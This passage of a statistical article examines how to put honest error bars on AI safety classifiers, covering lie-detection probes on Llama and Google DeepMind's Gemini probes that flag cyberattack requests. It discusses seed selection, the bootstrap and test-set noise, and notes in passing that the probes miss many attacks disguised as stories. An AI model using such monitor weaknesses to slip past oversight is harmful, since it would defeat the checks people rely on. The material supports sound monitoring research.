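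Goyal and colleagues also tested every probe on other kinds of lie, using the same test replies for all 64 runs. One of these test sets contains 167 lies and 100 honest replies in which Llama describes its own character. Probes with access to all the available layers had a mean AUROC of 0.806 on this set. Hanley and McNeil's approximation, which needs only the AUROC and the two counts, gives a standard error of 0.026 from the choice of replies. The intervals over the eight data draws do not include this error.

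The missing error also matters for one of the paper's more surprising results. On questions about weapons, where a model lies by picking a different answer from its usual one, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.570 to 0.492 as the probes gained access to hidden layers. This drop is larger than the intervals over data draws, but it was measured on 134 lies, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.026 from the test replies. The drop may well hold on new lies, because both AUROCs come from the same replies, so part of the error cancels in the difference, but showing this would require resampling the replies.

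### Resampling runs and items together

A two-way bootstrap includes the variation from both training runs and test outputs in one interval. It requires a table of saved scores with one row per run and one column per test output.

1. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement.
2. Draw harmful and harmless outputs separately, also with replacement. If several outputs come from one conversation or statement, draw the whole group.
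3. Calculate the TPR or AUROC of each drawn run on the drawn outputs, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times, and take the SD of the averages as the standard error or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as an interval.

All runs must use the same drawn outputs within a repetition. If each run used a separate draw, the shared error would partly average out, and the interval would be too narrow.

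The method has two known inaccuracies, which work in opposite directions. With only a few runs, it underestimates the variation between them, as the one-way bootstrap does. It also counts the remainder, the variation specific to one combination of run and output, about three times. This happens because each run and each output appears a random number of times, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the product of two such counts has a variance of $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$. The excess is small if there are many runs and outputs.

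Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. To compare two imaging methods, they ask several radiologists to read the same patients' scans, and calculate an AUROC for each radiologist. They call this a multi-reader, multi-case study. The readers correspond to training runs, the patients to test outputs and the imaging methods to recipes. An average over readers on the same patients contains an error that more readers cannot remove. The standard analyses, by Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz and by Obuchowski and Rockette, therefore treat both readers and patients as random samples. In the second of these, the variance of the mean AUROC over $r$ readers is

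$$\frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + (r-1)\,c}{r},$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance in skill between readers, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the error variance of one reader's AUROC, and $c$ is the covariance between the errors of two readers who see the same patients. As $r$ grows, the variance approaches $c$.

These methods also apply to repeated training, with one change. In radiology, having each reader use both imaging methods makes the comparison more precise, because a reader who is good with one is usually good with the other. A seed that produces a good classifier under one recipe usually has no such advantage under another, so using the same seeds for both recipes adds little precision. Using the same test outputs for both is still worthwhile.

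### Are lucky seeds really better?

Jordan split the 10,000 test images for his classifiers into two halves to find out whether a run that scores well on one test set is also better on new data. Of 60,000 runs with long training, the one that scored best on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half averaged only 0.02 percentage points above the mean on the second. After short training, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

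Jordan also derived an estimate of the true variance between runs, meaning the variance they would have on an unlimited test set. For $n$ test items,

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{error rate}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the variance across runs of the result on item $i$, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The subtracted term is the variance that his model of independent errors predicts, and anything beyond it reflects real differences between runs. After long training, the SD of 0.149 points on the test set corresponded to a true SD of only 0.033.

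The formula also works for the TPR, using only the harmful outputs. In the example with 200 outputs, suppose all eight runs flag the same 150 outputs, no run flags another ten, and exactly six runs flag each of the remaining 40. Each of these 40 has a variance of $\frac{8}{7} \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.214$, so independent errors would give the TPR a variance of $40 \times 0.214/200^2 = 0.00021$. The observed variance is 0.0004, so roughly half of the variance between these runs reflects real differences in quality, with a true SD of about 0.014.

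For binary classifiers, Jordan found a simpler benchmark. It assumes that all runs are equally good and that, of the outputs that 30% of runs call harmful, about 30% are harmful, and likewise for other percentages. The variance of the error rate between runs is then the mean error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test outputs. With an error rate of 5% on 2,000 outputs, the expected SD is 0.35 points. The formula predicted the spread almost perfectly in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan constructed from his images. A much larger SD suggests that some runs are really better than others.

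Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration with three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions, with an SD of 4.4 points. They estimated the sampling error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and described the training variance as "roughly twice as large".

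This probably compares the 7.7-point range of the three runs with the 3.4 points. If the 3.4 points are a 95% margin, the standard error from sampling is 1.7 points, and the SD between runs is about 2.5 times as large. For Jordan's classifiers after long training, sampling 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.23 points, so the SD between runs is 0.65 times as large on the test set and only 0.14 times as large after his correction. The size of the test sets cannot explain the difference, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a smaller one, which makes sampling error more important.

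The errors in the Greek experiment more likely had common causes. The weakest run failed to produce the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and one such fault loses points on many questions at once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe another case, in which changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. They attribute the drop to a change in the model's default answer. That change resembles the threshold shifts in the harmful-response detector, which moved the FPR but hardly affected the AUROC.

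Jordan's own exceptions also suggest that training runs can truly differ. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the SD on the test set was 2.24 points and the estimated true SD was 2.08, so nearly all the variation was real. For the smaller version, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. True differences also grew when the test data did not resemble the training data. Image classifiers trained on photographs had a true SD of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Both kinds of variation may have affected the Greek models, because they trained for a single pass and only about 15% of the reasoning examples in their training data were logic and commonsense questions.

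With three seeds, chance could also account for much of the gap. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true SD. At the lower end, training variation would be only slightly larger than sampling error. Their result still shows that a seed can matter more than the choice of test questions, because sampling alone would be very unlikely to produce a drop of nearly eight points.

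A classifier that screens AI outputs could resemble either case. Its AUROC may behave like Jordan's accuracies if training is long and stable and the test outputs resemble the training data. Its TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold are more sensitive to common causes, because a small shift in all the scores moves many outputs across the threshold together. A developer who has saved each run's decisions can apply Jordan's estimate to both rates without more training.

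## Choosing the best of 100 trained probes for Gemini

The highest-scoring of Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers was no better than average on new images. Developers still often train a classifier with many seeds and keep the best one, as Redwood Research did with its 25 runs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe design with 100 seeds, kept one probe per design, and drew error bars to show how much the result of this selection might vary.

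The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, as it processes a user's prompt. The probes screen only prompts, and the researchers leave probes for outputs to future work. The statistical questions are the same for both, because an output filter also has a TPR, an FPR and a seed.

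### One number from nine test sets

The designs differ mainly in how they combine token scores into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest averages them. The design finally selected, called rolling attention here, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and returns the highest.

Two of the nine test sets contain ordinary harmless prompts. Two more contain "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a known data breach happened. The other five contain attacks. Kramár and colleagues combine the results into a weighted error, which they call the loss:

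$$L = \frac{50\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{hard}} + 5\,\mathrm{FNR}}{57}.$$

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks the probe misses, or 1 minus the TPR. Each rate is an average over the test sets in its group. The paper's formula seems to weight each test set separately, but only group averages reproduce the published totals. False alarms on ordinary prompts have by far the largest weight because real attacks are rare, so a filter that often flagged ordinary prompts would mostly affect innocent users.

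For rolling attention, the three rates were 1.0%, 9.1% and 16.5%, which give a loss of 2.6%. Despite this low loss, the probe missed one attack in six on average, and 42% of the attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

Each seed used the threshold that minimised this loss on validation data. The reported result is the test loss of the seed with the lowest validation loss. The validation and test sets share no prompts, so the selected seed's luck on the validation data does not carry over to its test loss.

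### How much selection gained

The table shows test losses for three of the ten designs in the paper's seed analysis. The median seed is the one with the median validation loss.

| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention (selected design) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention with 20 heads, scored by the highest tokens | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
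| Linear with a moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Across the ten designs, selection reduced the test loss by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Two erratic designs, one of them in the second row, account for about 70% of the total reduction. For the linear design in the last row, selection made the result slightly worse. Each of these differences is between only two seeds, so a slightly worse result for one design is not evidence that selection does harm. The mean test loss of all 100 seeds would have been a steadier baseline.

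Kramár and colleagues advise developers to look for a better design before trying more seeds. The gap between their best design and a simple linear probe was over 13 times the median gain from selection and about five times the mean gain, so both comparisons support the advice.

The paper also notes that the best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, and suggests that better validation data might narrow this gap. The validation data could be improved considerably. The paper's overview of the data lists validation prompts for only two of the nine test categories. The ordinary short prompts used for validation exclude coding, whereas those in the test set are all about coding.

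Part of the gap is luck, however, because the lowest of 100 test losses is likely to be low partly by chance. The choice of test prompts gives the weighted error a standard error of about 0.002. If 100 equally good runs made independent errors on these prompts, the lowest test loss would be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.005, below the average. This equals the gap between the median and best seeds for rolling attention. Real runs agree on many prompts, so luck probably explains less than the full gap.

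The researchers saw the effect of selecting on noise more clearly when they used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps those that score well. Validation error dropped sharply early in the search, and the researchers believe that much of this drop came from lucky seeds. The resulting designs improved less on test data than on validation data. To reduce the problem, the researchers trained each candidate with several seeds before scoring it.

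### Why an SD over all seeds answers the wrong question

An SD over the 100 seeds describes how much performance varies between individual runs, but a developer who trains 100 probes and keeps the best needs to know how much the best probe's performance varies between batches of 100.

A simple model shows the difference. Let $V$ and $T$ be a run's validation and test losses, each measured in SDs from its mean, and let $r$ be their correlation. If both are normally distributed,

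$$T = rV + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is independent noise with an SD of 1. The lowest of 100 normal values is on average 2.51 SDs below the mean and has an SD of 0.43. The test loss of the selected run therefore has a mean of $-2.51r$ and a variance of

$$0.43^2 r^2 + (1-r^2) \approx 1 - 0.82r^2.$$

| Correlation between validation and test loss | Mean test loss of the selected run | SD of the selected run |
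|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | −2.01 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −2.51 | 0.43 |

Suppose the test losses of all runs have a mean of 3.0% and an SD of 0.5 points. If the loss used for selection has a correlation of 0.8 with the test loss, the selected probe would typically have a test loss of 2.0%, with an SD of 0.35 points. An ordinary SD bar from 2.5% to 3.5% would be centred too high and be too wide.

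The published results suggest a weaker correlation. In this model, choosing on validation data achieves a share $r$ of the gain from choosing on test data, where $r$ is the correlation. That share averaged 36% over the ten designs. With a correlation of 0.36, selection lowers the loss by about 0.9 SDs but hardly reduces the spread. The 36% is only a rough guide, because some of the designs are too erratic for a normal distribution to describe well.

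### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The obvious way to estimate the spread of the selected result is to resample the 100 runs with replacement, pick the run with the lowest validation loss each time, and record its test loss. But the overall winner appears in a resample with probability

$$1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{100} = 63.4\%,$$

and it wins every resample in which it appears. The runner-up wins only if it is drawn and the winner is not, which happens with probability $0.99^{100} - 0.98^{100} = 23.3\%$. The next two runs win 8.5% and 3.1% of the time.

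One of the four runs with the lowest validation losses is selected in 98.3% of resamples, so both ends of a 95% percentile interval must be test losses of these four runs. If their test losses, in order of validation rank, are 2.6%, 2.3%, 3.1% and 2.5%, the interval runs from 2.3% to 3.1%, whatever the other 96 test losses are.

Training more seeds would not help, because the resampled results would stay concentrated on a few values, while the true distribution is continuous. *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017) gives the large-sample probabilities that a resample's minimum is the smallest original observation (63.2%), the second smallest (23.3%), and so on in a geometric series. If validation loss were unrelated to test loss, the resampled variance would average only about 54% of the true variance and would vary widely around that average.

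The problem is limited to the end of the distribution. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) notes that the bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum of a sample. But Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020) prove in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* that it is valid in large samples for high quantiles and tail probabilities. A developer with enough runs can therefore bootstrap the loss that 5% of runs exceed, but not the loss of the best run.

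### A bootstrap with smoothed runs

Kramár and colleagues recognised that the ordinary bootstrap would keep selecting the same seed, so they used a smoothed version for each design.

1. Record the validation loss and test loss of every run.
2. Convert the test losses to logits, which keeps the results between 0 and 1 when they are converted back.
3. Remove failed runs, identified by a validation loss at the maximum penalty.
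4. Estimate a smooth joint density of validation loss and the logit of test loss. This amounts to placing a small bell-shaped hill over each run's pair of values and adding up the hills.
5. Draw a synthetic set of as many runs as there were real ones from this density, select the run with the lowest validation loss, and convert its test loss back to the ordinary scale.
6. Repeat step 5 for a total of 20,000 synthetic sets, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the selected test losses.

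Drawing from the smooth density is the same as picking a real run at random and adding a little noise to both of its losses. The winner is then slightly different each time, and a run that came fifth or tenth can win if its noise is favourable. Keeping each run's two losses together preserves the relationship between them, which determines how much selection helps.

Smoothing is known to fix some related bootstrap failures. *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (2010) examines estimates of a steadily decreasing density. The ordinary bootstrap's results still fluctuated widely with 10,000 observations, but the paper proves that drawing from a smoothed distribution solves the problem. Neither this proof nor a similar one in *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) covers selecting the best run.

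### One-sided bars and the width of the hills

Some of the resulting error bars extend far below the reported loss but hardly above it. In these cases, according to the paper, the selected seed did unusually badly on the test data for the best of 100, with a loss near the 95th percentile of the synthetic results instead of the median. Training another batch of 100 would then probably produce a better probe.

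The smoothing can also produce a one-sided bar. Scott's rule sets the width of the hills, and for 100 runs and two variables it gives each hill an SD of $100^{-1/6} = 0.46$ times the SD of the runs. If a few poor runs inflate that SD, the smoothing will add far too much noise to the good runs.

Suppose 90 runs have a loss of 3% on both validation and test data, and ten have a loss of 10% on both. The ten are poor but have not failed outright, so the filter keeps them. The best of 100 new runs would almost certainly have a loss of 3% again, so a correct interval would have practically no width. The smoothed bootstrap gives very different answers:

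| Smoothing | 95% interval for the selected test loss |
|---|---|
| Scott's rule, noise correlated like the two losses | 1.6% to 2.2% |
| Half that width, noise correlated like the two losses | 2.2% to 2.6% |
| Scott's rule, independent noise in the two losses | 2.1% to 4.2% |

In the first two rows, a synthetic run with an unusually low validation loss also has an unusually low test loss. The winner is therefore better than any real run, and the whole interval lies below 3%. On a chart, this would look like a one-sided bar with plenty of room for improvement. Common statistical software correlates the noise this way by default, but the paper does not specify the shape of the hills.

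The example is deliberately extreme, and the published summaries do not show how strongly the effect influenced the Gemini probes. But it could matter for the choice of design. A variant of rolling attention that uses the highest-scoring tokens had a slightly lower test loss (2.50% versus 2.64%), but the researchers decided not to focus on it because its error bars were far larger. Some of that extra width may come from the smoothing.

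A simple check is to repeat the calculation with hills half as wide and then twice as wide. If the interval changes substantially, the smoothing determines the result. The work on the maximum score estimator recommends widths that fit the data well, which here would mean widths based on the spread of the good runs. In a teaching example, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* uses an SD of $s/\sqrt{n}$, which for 100 runs would be less than a quarter of the width from Scott's rule.

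A developer who can train more probes does not need smoothing. With 1,000 runs, they can draw 100 at a time, and the best run overall will appear in only about 10% of the draws. For the same reason, 100 runs are enough to study a recipe that keeps the best of ten. Training a probe takes little enough compute to make this practical, especially as Kramár and colleagues save the language model's activations once and reuse them for every training run.

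Removing failed runs does little harm here, because a failed run has the worst possible validation loss and would not be selected. Even if ten of 100 runs failed, each synthetic set would contain 100 working runs instead of 90, which lowers the expected minimum of a normal sample by only 0.04 SDs.

### Comparing designs after selection

To compare two designs, the researchers bootstrapped the seeds of each, selected one probe from each set of 100, and counted how often one design's selected probe had the lower test loss. Rolling attention beat both linear designs every time and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons. It beat the best design from AlphaEvolve 51% of the time, so they treat these two as equally good.

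The description of this comparison does not mention smoothing. If the resampling omitted it, each design's results depend almost entirely on its four highest-ranked seeds, so a frequency of 99.6% is less precise than it looks. This makes no difference for the linear designs, because the lowest test loss from any of their seeds was 0.047, far above the selected probe's 0.026.

The result against ordinary attention is less certain. The best ordinary-attention seed had a test loss of 0.018, lower than any of the 100 rolling-attention seeds, but the chosen seed had a loss of 0.035. Ordinary attention did worse because its best probes weren't the ones selected on the validation data, so different validation data could change the result.

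The paper also says its top three designs significantly outperform all the baselines. But the figure for the variant with the larger error bars is only "more than 0.91" against ordinary attention, which does not meet the usual 95% standard.

### The missing test-set noise

The probe intervals do not include the error from the choice of test prompts, because Kramár and colleagues consider seed selection the main source of uncertainty for the probes. With test sets of this size, they argue, seed selection adds more variance than the sampling of prompts. They also compared the probes with language models prompted to classify the same requests. In their setup, these models always give the same answer to the same request, so the models' intervals include only the error from the choice of test prompts.

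The reason is convincing for designs whose loss varies a lot between seeds. With 20 heads, the median seed had a loss of 0.076 and the best seed had 0.022, a difference too large to attribute to a standard error of 0.002.

It is less convincing for rolling attention. If its test losses are roughly normally distributed, the gap of 0.005 between the median and best seeds suggests an SD of about 0.002 across seeds, because the lowest of 100 values is typically 2.5 SDs below the mean. Selecting the best seed can only reduce this spread, so the test-set error is probably at least as large as the error from seed selection. Leaving out the test-set error would make the interval for this design too narrow by a factor of 1.4 or more.

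Ten false alarms account for about 70% of the test-set variance. The selected probe raised them on one of the two sets of ordinary prompts, which contains 812 long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. This set is weighted so heavily that one more false alarm on it would raise the loss by 0.0005. Testing on four times as many long ordinary prompts would reduce the standard error by about a third.

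Because of this omission, neighbouring bars on the chart have different meanings. The bar for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier shows how the result might change with new test prompts, while a probe's bar shows how it might change with 100 new seeds and the same test prompts. Overlap between the two is therefore hard to interpret. To include both sources of variation in a probe's interval, one could use the two-way bootstrap from the previous section and repeat the selection in each resample.

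### One frozen probe or a recipe to rerun

Whether the interval should include variation between seeds depends on what the result is meant to describe. If a company deploys a probe it has already trained, the seed is fixed and the other 99 probes no longer matter. The company can measure that probe's error rates as precisely as it likes by testing it on enough fresh data.

On this view, including seed spread is harmful because it could make a well-tested probe look unreliable just because the results of other training runs varied, or suggest "room for improvement" that the deployed probe does not have. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide by engineers at the job site Indeed, applies a similar principle to language models that answer differently each time. If the product will call the model once per input, an analyst who has recorded several answers to each input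 may choose to use just one of them in each resample, so that the interval reflects actual use.

For the selected Gemini probe, test-set noise gives a 95% interval of about 2.2% to 3.0%. Fresh data would still be better, because this test set is no longer entirely independent. The researchers used it to compare designs, and they raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 after early results showed very high miss rates.

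One reason to include seed spread is that probes do not stay in use for long. A probe reads the activations of one language model, so a new version of Gemini needs a new probe. Developers may also have to retrain when attackers change their methods. Other companies cannot use Google's probe because their models have different activations. They can only repeat the training recipe, so for them the performance of Google's probe is a single draw from the distribution they care about.

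If these readers tested the frozen probe, say seed 37, on a million prompts, they would know almost exactly how well it performs but still not know whether their own best of 100 would do as well. More testing of frozen probes also would not show whether one design is better than another, because that claim includes probes that nobody has trained yet.

Kramár and colleagues write for other developers who want to deploy probes, and their main recommendations are about designs. An interval for the recipe is therefore the right choice, but it should include test-set noise as well, because a reader who repeats the recipe doesn't know its true performance on new prompts. Its description should also specify that the training data stayed the same. The training set has 3,175 prompts, of which only 41 are multi-turn attacks, and another company would have to collect its own. The published bars do not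 show how much the results would change with different training prompts or a different language model.

A Google safety team deciding whether to deploy the selected probe needs the other interval. It should freeze the weights and the threshold, run the probe on recent traffic and newly collected attacks, and report separate binomial intervals for the FPR and TPR. On the 812 long harmless prompts, for instance, ten false alarms give an FPR of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.59% to 2.25%. At the upper end, the true FPR would be nearly twice the measured rate, even if results varied little across the 100 seeds.
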